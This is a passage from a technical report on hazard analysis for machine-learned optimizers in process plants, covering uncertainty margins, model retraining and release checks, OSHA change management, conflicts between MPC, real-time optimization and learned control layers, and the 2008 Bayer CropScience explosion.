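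The part of the error common to all options matters a great deal for safety limits. If the model underestimates the pressure by the same amount for every option, it may still rank the costs correctly, but it will accept options that it should have discarded. Errors that are independent between options also let through options that exceed the limits. If 100,000 options would all exceed a limit by two standard deviations of the model's error, about 2,300 of them would still look acceptable. In a chiller plant, these could easily be among the cheapest options, because less cooling uses less energy, so the optimizer would tend to choose one of them.

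### What the uncertainty penalty can correct

The agent uses the disagreement between its ten networks as a measure of how unsure the model is. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of their predictions for a measurement with the upper limit $u$, and $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ the same for energy. The agent keeps the options for which

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

and then usually picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$. In the tests, $\alpha$ was 1. If the disagreement matched the true size of the errors, this margin would cut the 2,300 unsafe options that pass the filter to about 135.

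The energy penalty favours settings for which the networks' predictions agree. An option with a predicted 480 kW and a disagreement of 5 kW scores 485, so it beats one with a predicted 470 kW and a disagreement of 20 kW, which scores 490. The agent therefore tends to stay near settings for which it has plenty of data. But if the disagreement is the same for every option, the penalty raises every score equally and doesn't change the choice. The penalty also misses any error that all ten networks share, as it would if they all left out the pumps. This is a serious gap because the networks learned from the same data.

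When the agent explored, it reversed the penalty and favoured options on which the networks disagreed, because these might turn out well. In the same example, the scores become 475 and 450, so the agent picks the less certain option. The filter for limits still applied. At 288 decisions a day, an exploration rate of 5% means about 14 explorations. These explorations gave the networks the varied data they needed to learn what the pumps did, and a building can absorb an occasional poor choice. On the example column, however, the optimizer would write steam and pressure setpoints about 14 times a day partly because their effects were uncertain. Planned step tests would be safer. Engineers already use them when building an MPC, making small, deliberate moves while operators watch.

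### Evonik's models trained on physics

Another way to obtain varied data is to simulate it. Evonik's article *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (November 2026) describes COMPAS, a system that the company's Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers built a conventional simulation from physical laws and measured material data, and checked it against operating records. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation can take hours, while the trained models give a recommendation within seconds.

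One use is to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from hydrocarbons with similar properties. COMPAS reads current process data and shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it. Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

A simulation can vary each setting separately and include states that the plant has never been in, so models trained on it are much less likely to miss the effects of control actions. But all million scenarios come from the same simulation and share its errors. If the simulation assumes a clean condenser and the real one has since fouled, adding scenarios will only make the trained model's predictions more consistent with a clean condenser.

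Lademann and colleagues report that an agent trained in a physics simulation performed better than the rule-based controller in simulation but worse on the real heating network in Darmstadt. In simulation, the agent cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kWh. On the real network, operating costs were 8.6 cents per kWh with the agent and 8.3 with the rule-based controller, and the shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 °C instead of 1.1 °C. This happened even though engineers had calibrated the simulation with real data and its electricity and gas totals were within about 6% of measured values over two days. The real comparison lasted only three days and began from different tank temperatures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Unlike in Darmstadt, a person reviews each recommendation in COMPAS.

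That person may find the review difficult, because COMPAS saves energy partly by running closer to the product specification. Evonik says that operators of such plants often keep a safety margin on quality, which uses extra energy. Suppose that a product must be at least 99.0% pure and that the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points (both figures are invented). If COMPAS recommended the lowest-energy setting with a predicted purity of exactly 99.0%, the product would be off-spec about half the time, and more often if the search had picked a setting whose purity the model overestimated. A margin of 0.16 percentage points would reduce this to about 5%, before any effect of selection. An operator could not tell from a dashboard how much of the old margin was unnecessary and how much protected against these errors.

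Evonik's engineers are also working with Imubit, a supplier of learned optimizers, to try models built from plant data. The companies announced a pilot in Singapore in April (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). With either kind of model, the plant can check the predictions by logging predicted and measured steam use whenever operators accept a recommendation. If the measured savings keep falling short of the predictions, the optimizer is probably choosing settings where its model overestimates the savings, even if the model is right on average across all the settings the optimizer considers.

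## Retraining and model updates as control actions

When a model's predictions repeatedly differ from measured results, the people and software responsible for it must decide whether to retrain it on newer data, leave it in place, go back to an older version or change the limits it works within. Each choice affects how the optimizer will behave, so STPA can treat those people and software as a controller one level above the optimizer.

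The update pipeline is a controller that can release a model, withhold it, change its constraints or roll back to an earlier one. Its feedback includes test results, operators' reports and measures of how far the plant or its sensors have drifted from the training data. Its process model includes assumptions about the data, for example that the sensors were accurate when the plant recorded the data.

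*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats model updates as control actions in its analysis of an app that recommends hiking trails. The unsafe control actions in that analysis include upgrading the app's language model without proper analysis and reacting too late to poor performance. On a process plant, releasing a model has longer-lasting effects than most commands. If models were released monthly, each would write 8,640 pairs of setpoints to the example column before it was replaced.

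The table gives some unsafe control actions for the column's update pipeline. As before, H-1 is excessive pressure, H-2 is flooding and H-3 is too much butane in the bottom product.

| No. | Type | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-1 | Given | Release a model | A sensor was wrong during the training period | H-1, H-2 or H-3 |
| UP-2 | Given | Release a model | Equipment on bypass during the training period is back in service | H-1 |
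| UP-3 | Not given | Release a retrained model | The condenser has fouled since the current model's training period | H-1 |
| UP-4 | Not given | Roll back | The new model keeps lowering the pressure with the column close to flooding | H-2 |
| UP-5 | Given | Roll back | Technicians have recalibrated a sensor since the old model's training period | H-1, H-2 or H-3 |
| UP-6 | Wrong order | Widen the steam limits before releasing the model tested with them | The old model has never run in the wider range | H-1 |
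| UP-7 | Stopped too soon | Withhold a model that failed its tests | Nobody has found out why it failed | H-1, H-2 or H-3 |

UP-2 is hard to catch because every reading in the data can be correct. Suppose the column's feed normally passes through a preheater that adds 0.5 MW, and the plant bypasses the preheater for three weeks of repairs. Steam must then supply that heat, which takes another 0.9 t/h, so 10.9 t/h loads the condenser no more than 10.0 t/h did before. A model retrained on those weeks learns that 10.9 t/h is routine. Once the preheater is back, 10.9 t/h sends about 6.1 MW to a condenser that can remove only 6.0 MW on a hot day. The moving limit would hold the setpoint at 10.3 t/h, but the fixed clamp of 12 t/h would allow 10.9 t/h. To prevent this, engineers need a log of which equipment was in service so they can label or exclude the bypass weeks.

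### Daily retraining at the chiller plants

DeepMind retrained its chiller agent every day on all the data collected so far, although each day added only about 300 samples. The engineers could not judge a new model by its results on the plant because weather, load and equipment condition kept changing. To compare two versions fairly, they would have had to run them side by side for longer than the tests allowed. Savings at one site rose over the months, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much came from better models, software fixes or cooler weather.

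They relied instead on tests of whether the model's predictions responded to its actions. With help from cooling experts and past data, they worked out a few dozen relationships between an action and its effect. One test took a moment when the chillers had a setpoint of 42 °F, moved the setpoint by 0.5 °F in the model's input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. When there were too many tests to read one by one, the engineers combined them into a score:

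$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{e_r}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the number of relationships, $e_r$ is the average gap between the predicted and expected change for relationship $r$, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

A model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about one relationship. Suppose a model has a scaled error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 2.0 on the thirtieth. Its average error is 0.16, which is lower than that of a model with an error of 0.2 on all thirty. If the thirtieth relationship is the effect of steam on pressure, the first model is more dangerous despite its better score. Every relationship that bears on a hazard in a process plant should therefore have its own pass mark.

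Refineries can run similar checks. *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*, by Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit, describes an Imubit tool that shows how strongly a model's outputs respond to each input. In a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, some responses should change sign as the unit goes from cracking the feed too little to cracking it too much. Engineers can check whether the model has learned these sign changes.

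A model can pass all these tests and still have learned from a faulty sensor. Automatic checks at the chiller plants caught many data problems, such as missing readings, but the engineers found others only by watching the agent closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

Slow sensor drift was one of the harder problems. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the common supply pipe measure nearly the same water, so a growing gap between them reveals drift. In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, and the agent learned to compensate. The limit in the pipe was 45 °F, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the pipe.

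That correction would become an error as soon as someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor. A request for 47 °F would then produce water 2 °F over the limit. Daily retraining might not fix this quickly. If the record held 60 days of data, the first day after the recalibration would make up only 1.6% of the next training set, and the first week about 10%. The networks might adapt sooner if they had learned to compare the two sensors. Having the technician report the recalibration would be safer, because engineers could then correct the old readings before the next release.

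### New versions at Yokkaichi

The model at Yokkaichi changed much less often. Its 35-day run ended on 21 February 2022, and a new version went live in April, after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa had revised the model to make it more stable, using its behaviour in operation and data analyses from ENEOS Materials. The first version had given advice for six months before it controlled the valves, but the new one almost certainly did not have a trial that long, because it was released at most ten weeks after the run ended.

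A shutdown is a convenient time to release a new model because the column isn't running. But maintenance crews often clean heat exchangers and recalibrate sensors during a shutdown, so the plant that starts up may differ from the one in the training data. If the level then behaves oddly, the cause could be the new model or the changed plant. Running the old model for the first few days after startup would help engineers tell which.

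When plant staff later spoke to Yokogawa, they were building another model and said they could go "right back" to the current one if the new one didn't work. This is a useful safeguard, but the staff would need to define "didn't work" before the release. The current model keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff want about 2%. A new model that held the level within 4% would miss that goal, yet going back would make the level less steady. The old model may also have become less suitable in the meantime, as in UP-5.

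| | Chiller agent | Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Every day | April 2022, with another in preparation at the time of the interview |
| Checks before release | Tests of predicted responses to actions | First model: simulator, past data, live data and six months of advice. Second model: Yokogawa describes no tests |
| Checks in operation | Automatic data checks, comparison with the decisions of Trane's controller | Level and alarms; during the project, daily comments on the data and weekly meetings |
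| Fallback | Trane's controller | Manual operation; for the next model, also the current one |

The chiller engineers could detect a model that ignored its actions before putting it in control, but they had no quick way to notice one that saved a few per cent less than the previous day's model. At Yokkaichi, a large error would show up in the liquid level. But the 35-day run took place in winter, so an error that appeared only in summer heat could have stayed hidden for months after the April release.

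Neither account names the person who approved a release. Luo and colleagues also do not state whether every daily model had to pass the tests. The site operator's switch gave control to the agent as a whole, so it was not a check on any particular version. At Yokkaichi, the vendor revised the model and the plant supplied data and knowledge, so it is unclear which of them judged the result safe. Both projects may have had an approver whom the accounts leave out. A plant can avoid this doubt by naming one person on site who must approve each release. Having such a person matters even more if the vendor has remote access.

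### Three extensions of STPA

Analysts have seldom applied STPA to how models are developed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers on STPA and machine learning and lists only two that modelled the development process. Its extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, draws control loops around data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. DeepSTPA also divides the model into its internal layers and looks for faults in each.

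Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency brake for cars, trained by reinforcement learning. They identified unsafe actions by developers, such as writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal. They also found that an image filter inside the network could miss information about the road if its window or step was too large. They compared the method with a published STPA of an emergency brake and rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive, but slower and more difficult. These are their own qualitative ratings, and they did not test whether the analysis made the brake safer.

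The development loops are the more useful addition for a process plant. At Yokkaichi, they would lead an analyst to ask who designed the reward and what it left out. The analysis of layers is less convincing, because an oversized filter is a design flaw without a stated context, and testing the whole model might reveal the filter's effects more easily.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, cover systems that change their own behaviour while running. They separate the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which alters it, and look for unsafe control actions in both. They also classify each adaptation by its effect on safety:

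- Type 0 does not affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II also chooses from a fixed set, but each option is safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first.
- Type III creates options that engineers could not show to be safe beforehand, so the system must assess them as it runs.

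The chiller agent's daily models resemble Type III because nobody could test a model's weights (its trained numbers) until training produced them. Returning to an old model at Yokkaichi resembles Type II because the old model is safe only if the plant still matches the data it was trained on. The fit is loose because people decide on the release there.

Diemert and Weber applied the method to a simple water heater of their own, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions, respectively. In the water heater, late information about the incoming flow could lead the managing system to choose the wrong controller settings and overheat the water. The three cases show that analysts can apply the method to different kinds of system, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get the same results, or whether ordinary STPA would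 have found as much.

RL-STPA covers testing and retraining in more detail. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone and flew it past a tree 20 times at each of five wind speeds.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training. With three trees and no wind, the success rate fell to 90%. They then added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not publish results for the retrained drone, so there is no evidence yet that the retraining step works.

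The operating limit is also based on few runs. At 95% confidence, one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and no failures in 20 runs is consistent with a rate as high as 14%. In some calm runs that counted as successes, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m.

A plant that borrows this method should count any broken safety limit as a failure. About 300 simulated runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a new model for the column fails in less than 1% of such runs. The engineers would have to repeat these runs for every release, because training that improves the model's response to a cooling failure might worsen its response to a change of feed.

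### Is retraining a change?

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates processes that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, such as 4.5 tonnes or more of flammable gas. Paragraph (l) of its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is about management of change. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the rule, employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any change, these procedures must address:

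- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period needed
- who has to authorize it

Workers affected by the change must receive information and training before the affected part of the process starts up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

Neither the rule nor OSHA's guidance mentions machine learning, so whether retraining within approved limits is a change is open to dispute. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* states that operators need flexibility within the established operating limits, and that operation outside those limits requires review. By that reasoning, a retrained optimizer that keeps within the limits does what an operator could do without a review. But the same guidance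 counts "computer program revisions" as changes, along with changes in operating conditions to improve yield.

Outside the process industries, Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* describes any update to a model's weights as "functionally a new model", even if the version number stays the same. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) counts a change in the value of a process variable as risk-relevant. Taken literally, that would cover all 576 setpoints that the column's optimizer writes each day, so a plant has to decide which changes to treat as risk-relevant.

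Reviewing every release may also be impractical. *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes Imubit's use of "continuously learning" models in closed-loop control. A plant that retrained daily would need 365 authorizations a year, and the person signing them might soon stop reading them. A slow review can also be dangerous because it leaves an outdated model in control, as in UP-3.

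The argument from approved limits holds only if the limits prevent the hazard. On the example column, 11.2 t/h of steam was within the clamp but more than the condenser could handle. If fixed clamps are the only protection, a retrained model can introduce a new hazard without leaving its approved range, so the plant should treat retraining as a change. If the DCS enforces limits that move with the condenser's capacity, the model's weights matter much less.

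A reasonable compromise would be to put the update pipeline itself through a full review. Reviewers would approve rules for the training data, tests with pass marks, operating limits, a named approver and a way to roll back. These would act as a design specification, and a model that met it would resemble a replacement in kind. OSHA might not accept that reading, but its guidelines allow an authorized person to review minor, well-understood changes with a checklist. For complex changes, OSHA suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from operations, maintenance and safety staff. A new input, a new objective, a wider limit or modified equipment would call for the hazard evaluation.

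Small approved changes can add up. If each day's model favoured 0.02 t/h more steam than the last, the setpoint would rise by 0.6 t/h in a month, even though no single release looked unusual. Engineers should therefore compare each new model with both the previous day's model and the one that passed the last full review. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) describes regular meetings at the Big West refinery in which operations, engineering and management staff deal with shifts in model performance. Such meetings would be a good place to review the month's releases together.

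## A refinery unit with real-time optimization, predictive control and a learned optimizer

One of the most detailed public accounts of a learned optimizer in refining comes from the Big West refinery in Utah. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit describe the project in PTQ (2025). The optimizer's first task was to run a debutanizer, a column that separates gasoline from butane and other light hydrocarbons. The column was too small and often flooded, which limited how much oil the catalytic cracker upstream could convert. The optimizer adjusts the reboiler's heat and the temperature of the returning reflux, and operators can turn it off. Throughput rose by 2%.

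The article omits much of what an analyst needs to draw the control structure. It describes the software as connected to either advanced process control or the DCS, without saying which applies to this column, and it doesn't mention an RTO layer or the SIS. The connection matters because an MPC on such a column would probably adjust the reboiler too. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi, 2022) gives the model used by another debutanizer's MPC, which sets the reboiler temperature, reflux flow, top pressure and product flow. Since Big West's arrangement is unknown, the analysis below uses invented examples.

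### How MPC chooses its targets

*Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) explains that refinery MPC usually works in two stages. The first calculates the most profitable steady-state targets, and the second moves the plant towards them. The first stage is a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum within straight-line limits. Its answer normally lies at a corner where limits meet, and a small change can make a distant corner the best one.

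Suppose two columns share a cooling-water supply. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the extra feed sent to each, with equal profit per unit. The MPC has to solve

$$\max\; u_1 + u_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_1 + g\,u_2 \le 10, \quad 0 \le u_1, u_2 \le 10$$

where $g$ is the cooling that the second column needs per unit of feed, relative to the first.

| $g$ | Best $(u_1, u_2)$ | Profit |
|---|---|---|
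| 1.05 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 1.01 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 1.00 | Any split that adds up to 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | (0.1, 10) | 10.1 |
| 0.95 | (0.5, 10) | 10.5 |

When $g$ falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the MPC moves nearly all the feed from one column to the other to gain 1% in profit. A revised price from the layer above can have the same effect. With $g$ at 1, raising the value of the second column's feed from 0.95 to 1.05 changes the solution from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A learned optimizer that updates prices or model gains every five minutes could therefore shift the feed back and forth between the columns several times an hour, even if each update is tiny.

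A wrong model has a less obvious effect. Suppose the MPC uses 0.95 but the true value is 1.05. Its targets of (0.5, 10) need 11 units of cooling, 10% more than is available. The MPC normally adds the gap between measured and predicted values to its next prediction, so it soon lowers its targets. It settles at (0, 9.52), which uses exactly 10 units of cooling. The best answer is (10, 0), so the plant loses 4.8% of the available profit. Feedback does not correct this loss, because no limit is broken and the measured and predicted values now agree.

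MPC can also make large moves to separate two measurements of the same quantity. The debutanizer that O'Connor and colleagues modelled has an analyzer that measures heavier material in the overhead product, and a pressure-corrected temperature that should track it. Suppose a model predicts that one reading responds as $u_1 + u_2$ and the other as $u_1 + 0.95u_2$. To raise the first by 0.1 and hold the second still, the MPC would raise $u_2$ by 2 and lower $u_1$ by 1.9. If the readings are really equivalent, both rise by 0.1 and the large moves fail to separate them.

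The worst such case in the published model involved the setpoints for reboiler temperature and top pressure, which are similar to the two on the example column. O'Connor and colleagues round the model's gains so that nearly equal ratios become either equal or clearly different. At the threshold they suggest, this changes no gain by more than about 4.4%. If a learned optimizer then sends conflicting targets for the two readings, the MPC gives up the less important target instead of trying to meet both.

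### Three ways to connect a learned optimizer

Suppose the example column also has an MPC that writes the steam and pressure setpoints every minute. The MPC holds the butane in the bottom product at a target while keeping the column below its flooding limit. An RTO program recalculates the butane target every few hours. The learned optimizer could send targets to the MPC, write setpoints alongside it, or replace it.

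| Arrangement | Variables with two commanders | Missing feedback to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sends targets to MPC | Butane target: RTO and learned optimizer | Which limits the MPC is holding, which valves are saturated (fully open or shut), whether the MPC is on |
| Writes setpoints beside MPC | Steam or pressure setpoint, unless each has one owner | The MPC's planned moves; in the other direction, the optimizer's new setpoints |
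| Replaces MPC | Any setpoint that RTO also writes | Saturated valves and clamped setpoints, which the MPC used to take into account |

Imubit's software can work in more than one of these ways. According to Imubit, it writes targets minute by minute to existing advanced control or to the DCS, within limits that plant engineers set. A later issue of PTQ (2025) describes products that combine advanced control and economic optimization in one application.

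If the learned optimizer sends targets to the MPC, the MPC remains the only automatic controller that writes the steam and pressure setpoints, but a target can drift when the MPC cannot reach it. Suppose the bottom product contains 2.0% butane and the target is 1.8%, but the MPC cannot add steam because the column is close to flooding. The learned optimizer receives no signal that the flooding limit is active, so it lowers the target by 0.05 percentage points at each write. After an hour the target is 1.2%. If the feed then drops and the column can take more steam, the MPC will raise the steam to reach 1.2%, which was never a sensible target, and may overload the condenser.

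Rosenthal's language model had almost the opposite fault. After a disturbance pushed product purity off target, the language model sometimes adopted the disturbed value as the new target, and the MPC then held the column there. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. Rosenthal had prompted the language model to minimize error without making clear that the original specification was the reference. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the fault occurred in none of ten runs.

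A learned program can also change an MPC's behavior without sending it targets. Hedrick, Reynolds and colleagues use reinforcement learning to retune an MPC while it runs. The learned program and the engineers then both set the MPC's tuning, and an operator watching only the targets would miss the change.

If the learned optimizer and the MPC both write the steam setpoint, the MPC replaces the optimizer's value within a minute, so that value is in force for at most a fifth of each five-minute cycle. If the optimizer sets the pressure and the MPC sets the steam, they avoid this conflict but still affect each other through the column. When the optimizer lowers the pressure, the column moves closer to flooding and the MPC has to cut the steam. The MPC can respond only after the column has changed, unless engineers make the pressure setpoint an input to its model.

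Replacing MPC removes one source of conflict, but it also removes a layer that handled limits explicitly. The Yokkaichi optimizer works without an MPC, although it did not replace one, since advanced control had already failed there. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the optimizer as running on a dedicated station that exchanges data with the DCS.

Rosenthal also ran the language model above ordinary control loops without an MPC. Across four feed disturbances at the normal operating point, the accumulated error was about two to eight times that of the same loops with fixed setpoints. The language model used the faulty prompt in these runs, and an optimizer trained on the column might do much better. It would still have to outperform fixed setpoints, which are the baseline for a column without MPC.

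### Why two optimizers can cycle

The simplest cycle occurs when the two optimizers use different models. Suppose RTO uses $g = 1.05$ for the two columns and the learned optimizer uses 0.95, and both write feed targets to the same MPC. Each time RTO runs, it sets the targets to (10, 0), and the learned optimizer's next write changes them to (0.5, 10). Different objectives can cause the same swing even when the models match, for instance if RTO minimizes energy per tonne while the learned optimizer maximizes throughput.

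Two controllers can also cycle when they have the same aim and write different variables. Suppose the learned optimizer sets the example column's steam, and an MPC sets the heat from a feed preheater. The condenser's load is 0.1 MW above target. The optimizer cuts the steam by 0.18 t/h, which removes 0.1 MW, and the MPC cuts the preheater by 0.1 MW. The load is now 0.1 MW below target, so both add the heat back. If one controller corrects a fraction $a$ of the error and the other a fraction $b$ before either receives the result, the error $e$ becomes

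$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - a - b)\,e$$

With $a = b = 1$, the error changes sign every round forever. With both at 1.1, it grows by 20% per round, although either controller alone would bring it close to zero. Testing each controller separately would not reveal this.

Traditional RTO waits for the plant to settle before updating its model, and the methods for detecting a steady state are fragile, according to *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026). A learned optimizer that changes setpoints every five minutes could keep the plant from ever looking steady. RTO would then stop updating its model or treat a changing plant as settled. Newer RTO methods avoid the wait by updating the model with data collected while the plant is changing.

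### Defences and what they cost

Separating two controllers in time stops them from correcting the same error at once. Under Skogestad's rule, a layer above an MPC with a 10-minute time constant should respond over 40 to 100 minutes. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) separates its real-time layer from the one above by a factor of 10 to 100, which here would mean at least 100 minutes. The learned optimizer could still write new targets every five minutes if it changed them slowly enough, but it would then give up the savings from short-lived opportunities that vendors often cite as a reason to buy one.

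*Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) adds a term to the faster loop that responds to how quickly the slower one is changing, which preserves stability without separating the two loops' timescales. Designers must know how the faster loop settles for each command from the slower one. They usually do for a simple cascade, but they may not for an MPC that switches between corners.

Giving each variable one owner prevents overwriting, but the preheater example shows that each limit needs an owner too. If the MPC alone corrects the condenser's load, the learned optimizer can choose steam targets within the remaining room. RTO and the learned optimizer also should not both set the butane target. For example, RTO could set a permitted range, and the learned optimizer could choose a target within it.

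A target needs some distance from a shared limit. In Rosenthal's tests, the purity specification and the safety gate's upper limit were both 99%. The MPC often settled above the specification by up to 0.06 percentage points, so the gate blocked the proposal. This accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. At one operating point, the gate rejected even the specification, and all 50 runs ended in their first cycle. Setting the target below the limit by more than the MPC's usual error would have avoided most of these rejections.

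The MPC should report saturation status to the layer above for every target. It could return the value in use, the limit that prevents further movement and the blocked direction. The learned optimizer in the flooding example would then stop lowering the butane target at 1.8%. Such limits are routine in practice. Siang and O'Connor examined 200 days of records from an industrial MPC with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables. One manipulated variable was at its lower limit 96.5% of the time, and another 55.5%. A layer above that counted on lowering either one further would often have planned moves the MPC could not make.

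Siang and O'Connor also developed a way to work out which manipulated variable the MPC uses to hold each limit. On a distillation column, steam usually controls the purity of the bottom product. If the MPC starts using steam to hold the pressure drop instead, the column may be flooding. This information would be useful feedback for a learned optimizer as well as for the operators.

The remaining defence is to make the layers' models consistent. *Modifier-Adaptation for Real-Time Optimal Periodic Operation* (2023) notes that the optimization and control layers usually have different models and time horizons, and adds a calculation that converts the upper layer's optimum into a reference the lower layer can follow. *Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization for the Control of Systems* (2024) uses the same model for long-term planning and real-time optimization of groups of electrolyzers.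 Sharing a model prevents disagreement between layers, but any error in the model then affects both.

Modifier adaptation, a family of RTO methods, corrects the model with measured responses from the plant. For the two columns, engineers could raise $u_2$ by 1 and find that cooling use rises by 1.05 instead of the model's 0.95. The corrected calculation then gives the right corner. Dake and colleagues point out that such responses are hard to estimate accurately. Here the two models differ by only 0.1 units of cooling, or 1% of the supply, which ordinary sensor noise could hide.

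### What ISO 15746 provides

The international standard ISO 15746 covers integrating advanced process control and optimization. It was written to address a related problem, which is that suppliers' products work in isolation and plants end up buying duplicate functions. The first part, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2015), divides such a system into modules for soft sensors, advanced control, optimization and performance assessment. A learned optimizer fits within its definitions because they include data-driven models.

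That part excludes control strategy and the interfaces and communication protocols between modules, so it doesn't specify a saturation signal or which of two modules may write a setpoint. It does give a plant and its suppliers common names for the modules, which helps when they draw a control structure. A second part covers activity models and information exchange.

The third part, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2020), sets checkpoints for verification and validation from requirements to support. Some indicators are calculated and others are judged as pass or fail. One calculated indicator, the mean squared difference between a setpoint and the measured value, shows how well the plant follows its setpoints but not whether the setpoints are good. A column that held steam at exactly 11.2 t/h on a hot day would get the best possible score, even if that was a poor setpoint for the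 conditions. A plant could use the pass-or-fail format for its own checks, such as whether every setpoint has one writer and every target has a return signal.

### Is a learned optimizer just advanced control?

Many in the industry would describe a learned optimizer as another supervisory layer above existing control. Imubit presents its software this way, with existing control continuing to do the fast work. At an industry event reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), panelists from technology suppliers said that AI would not replace process control systems. Plants already have clamps, operator training and change procedures for MPC, and a learned optimizer that writes the same setpoints can use them all.

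MPC can also be hard to understand. Siang and O'Connor report that operators sometimes switch off an entire controller because nobody can explain why it is cutting the feed. Tan (2026) argues in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that linear models miss effects such as catalyst ageing and fouling, which is a technical reason to use the newer software. Tan works for Imubit, but the limitation is real, and a plant that insisted on linear MPC would forgo some savings.

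The main reply is that the usual checks reveal less about a learned model. An MPC with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables has at most 1,890 steady-state gains, so engineers can inspect each one and calculate which corner of the feasible region the MPC will push the unit toward. A neural network has no such table of gains, so engineers tend to rely on how well it predicts.

Dake and colleagues used a simulated vinyl acetate plant with a single best operating point to test whether models that predict well are good enough for real-time optimization (RTO). They trained six kinds of data-driven model, 20 times each, on more varied data than a real plant would normally allow. All six passed the usual validation tests, but five were useless for RTO. In the worst cases, a hybrid of physical equations and neural networks lost nearly 30% of the profit, and a purely data-driven model lost more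 than 50%. The one kind that worked had learned from direct measurements of reaction rates, which plants seldom have. A conventional model with the right equations lost about 1.3%, even with 1% sensor noise.

Profit at the best operating point was 7.4% of revenue, so a 30% loss of profit is only about 2% of revenue. The study measured profit but not safety, and it let RTO move directly to the optimum it calculated, whereas a plant with step limits could stop partway if results got worse. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a model that predicts accurately will also select good operating points. Plants rely on that assumption when they approve a learned optimizer based on its prediction record.

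Plants should therefore manage a learned optimizer like other advanced control in most respects, including ownership, limits and operator authority, but they should also test its decisions. Dake and colleagues recommend requiring a data-driven model to find the known optimum of a benchmark before anyone tries it on a plant. For the two columns, engineers could set $g$ to 0.95 and then 1.05 in a simulation and check that the optimizer picks the right corner each time. They should also let $g$ drift between 0.99 and 1.01, with the MPC and RTO running, and check that the feed does not swing back and forth.

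## The Bayer CropScience explosion of 2008: trips and bypasses an optimizer cannot see

A learned optimizer can conflict with the SIS as well as with RTO and MPC. If it receives no trip or bypass signals, it may keep writing setpoints after a trip has shut off the steam, or run the process close to a limit while a bypass has disabled the trip.

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, after operators started it up with safety functions bypassed. Two workers died. No learned optimizer was involved, but people can make the same mistakes, and this accident is a well-documented case of some people disabling a protection that others relied on.

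### Feeding a cold, empty vessel

The unit made the insecticide methomyl and produced waste solvent containing up to about 22% methomyl. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how a 17-cubic-metre vessel called the residue treater broke down the methomyl so that the plant could burn the solvent in a boiler. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and at high concentration the reaction can run away. Operators were supposed to part-fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste. The hot solvent would then dilute the methomyl and break it down about as fast as it arrived.

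Three interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating. All three ran inside the DCS because the plant had no separate SIS.

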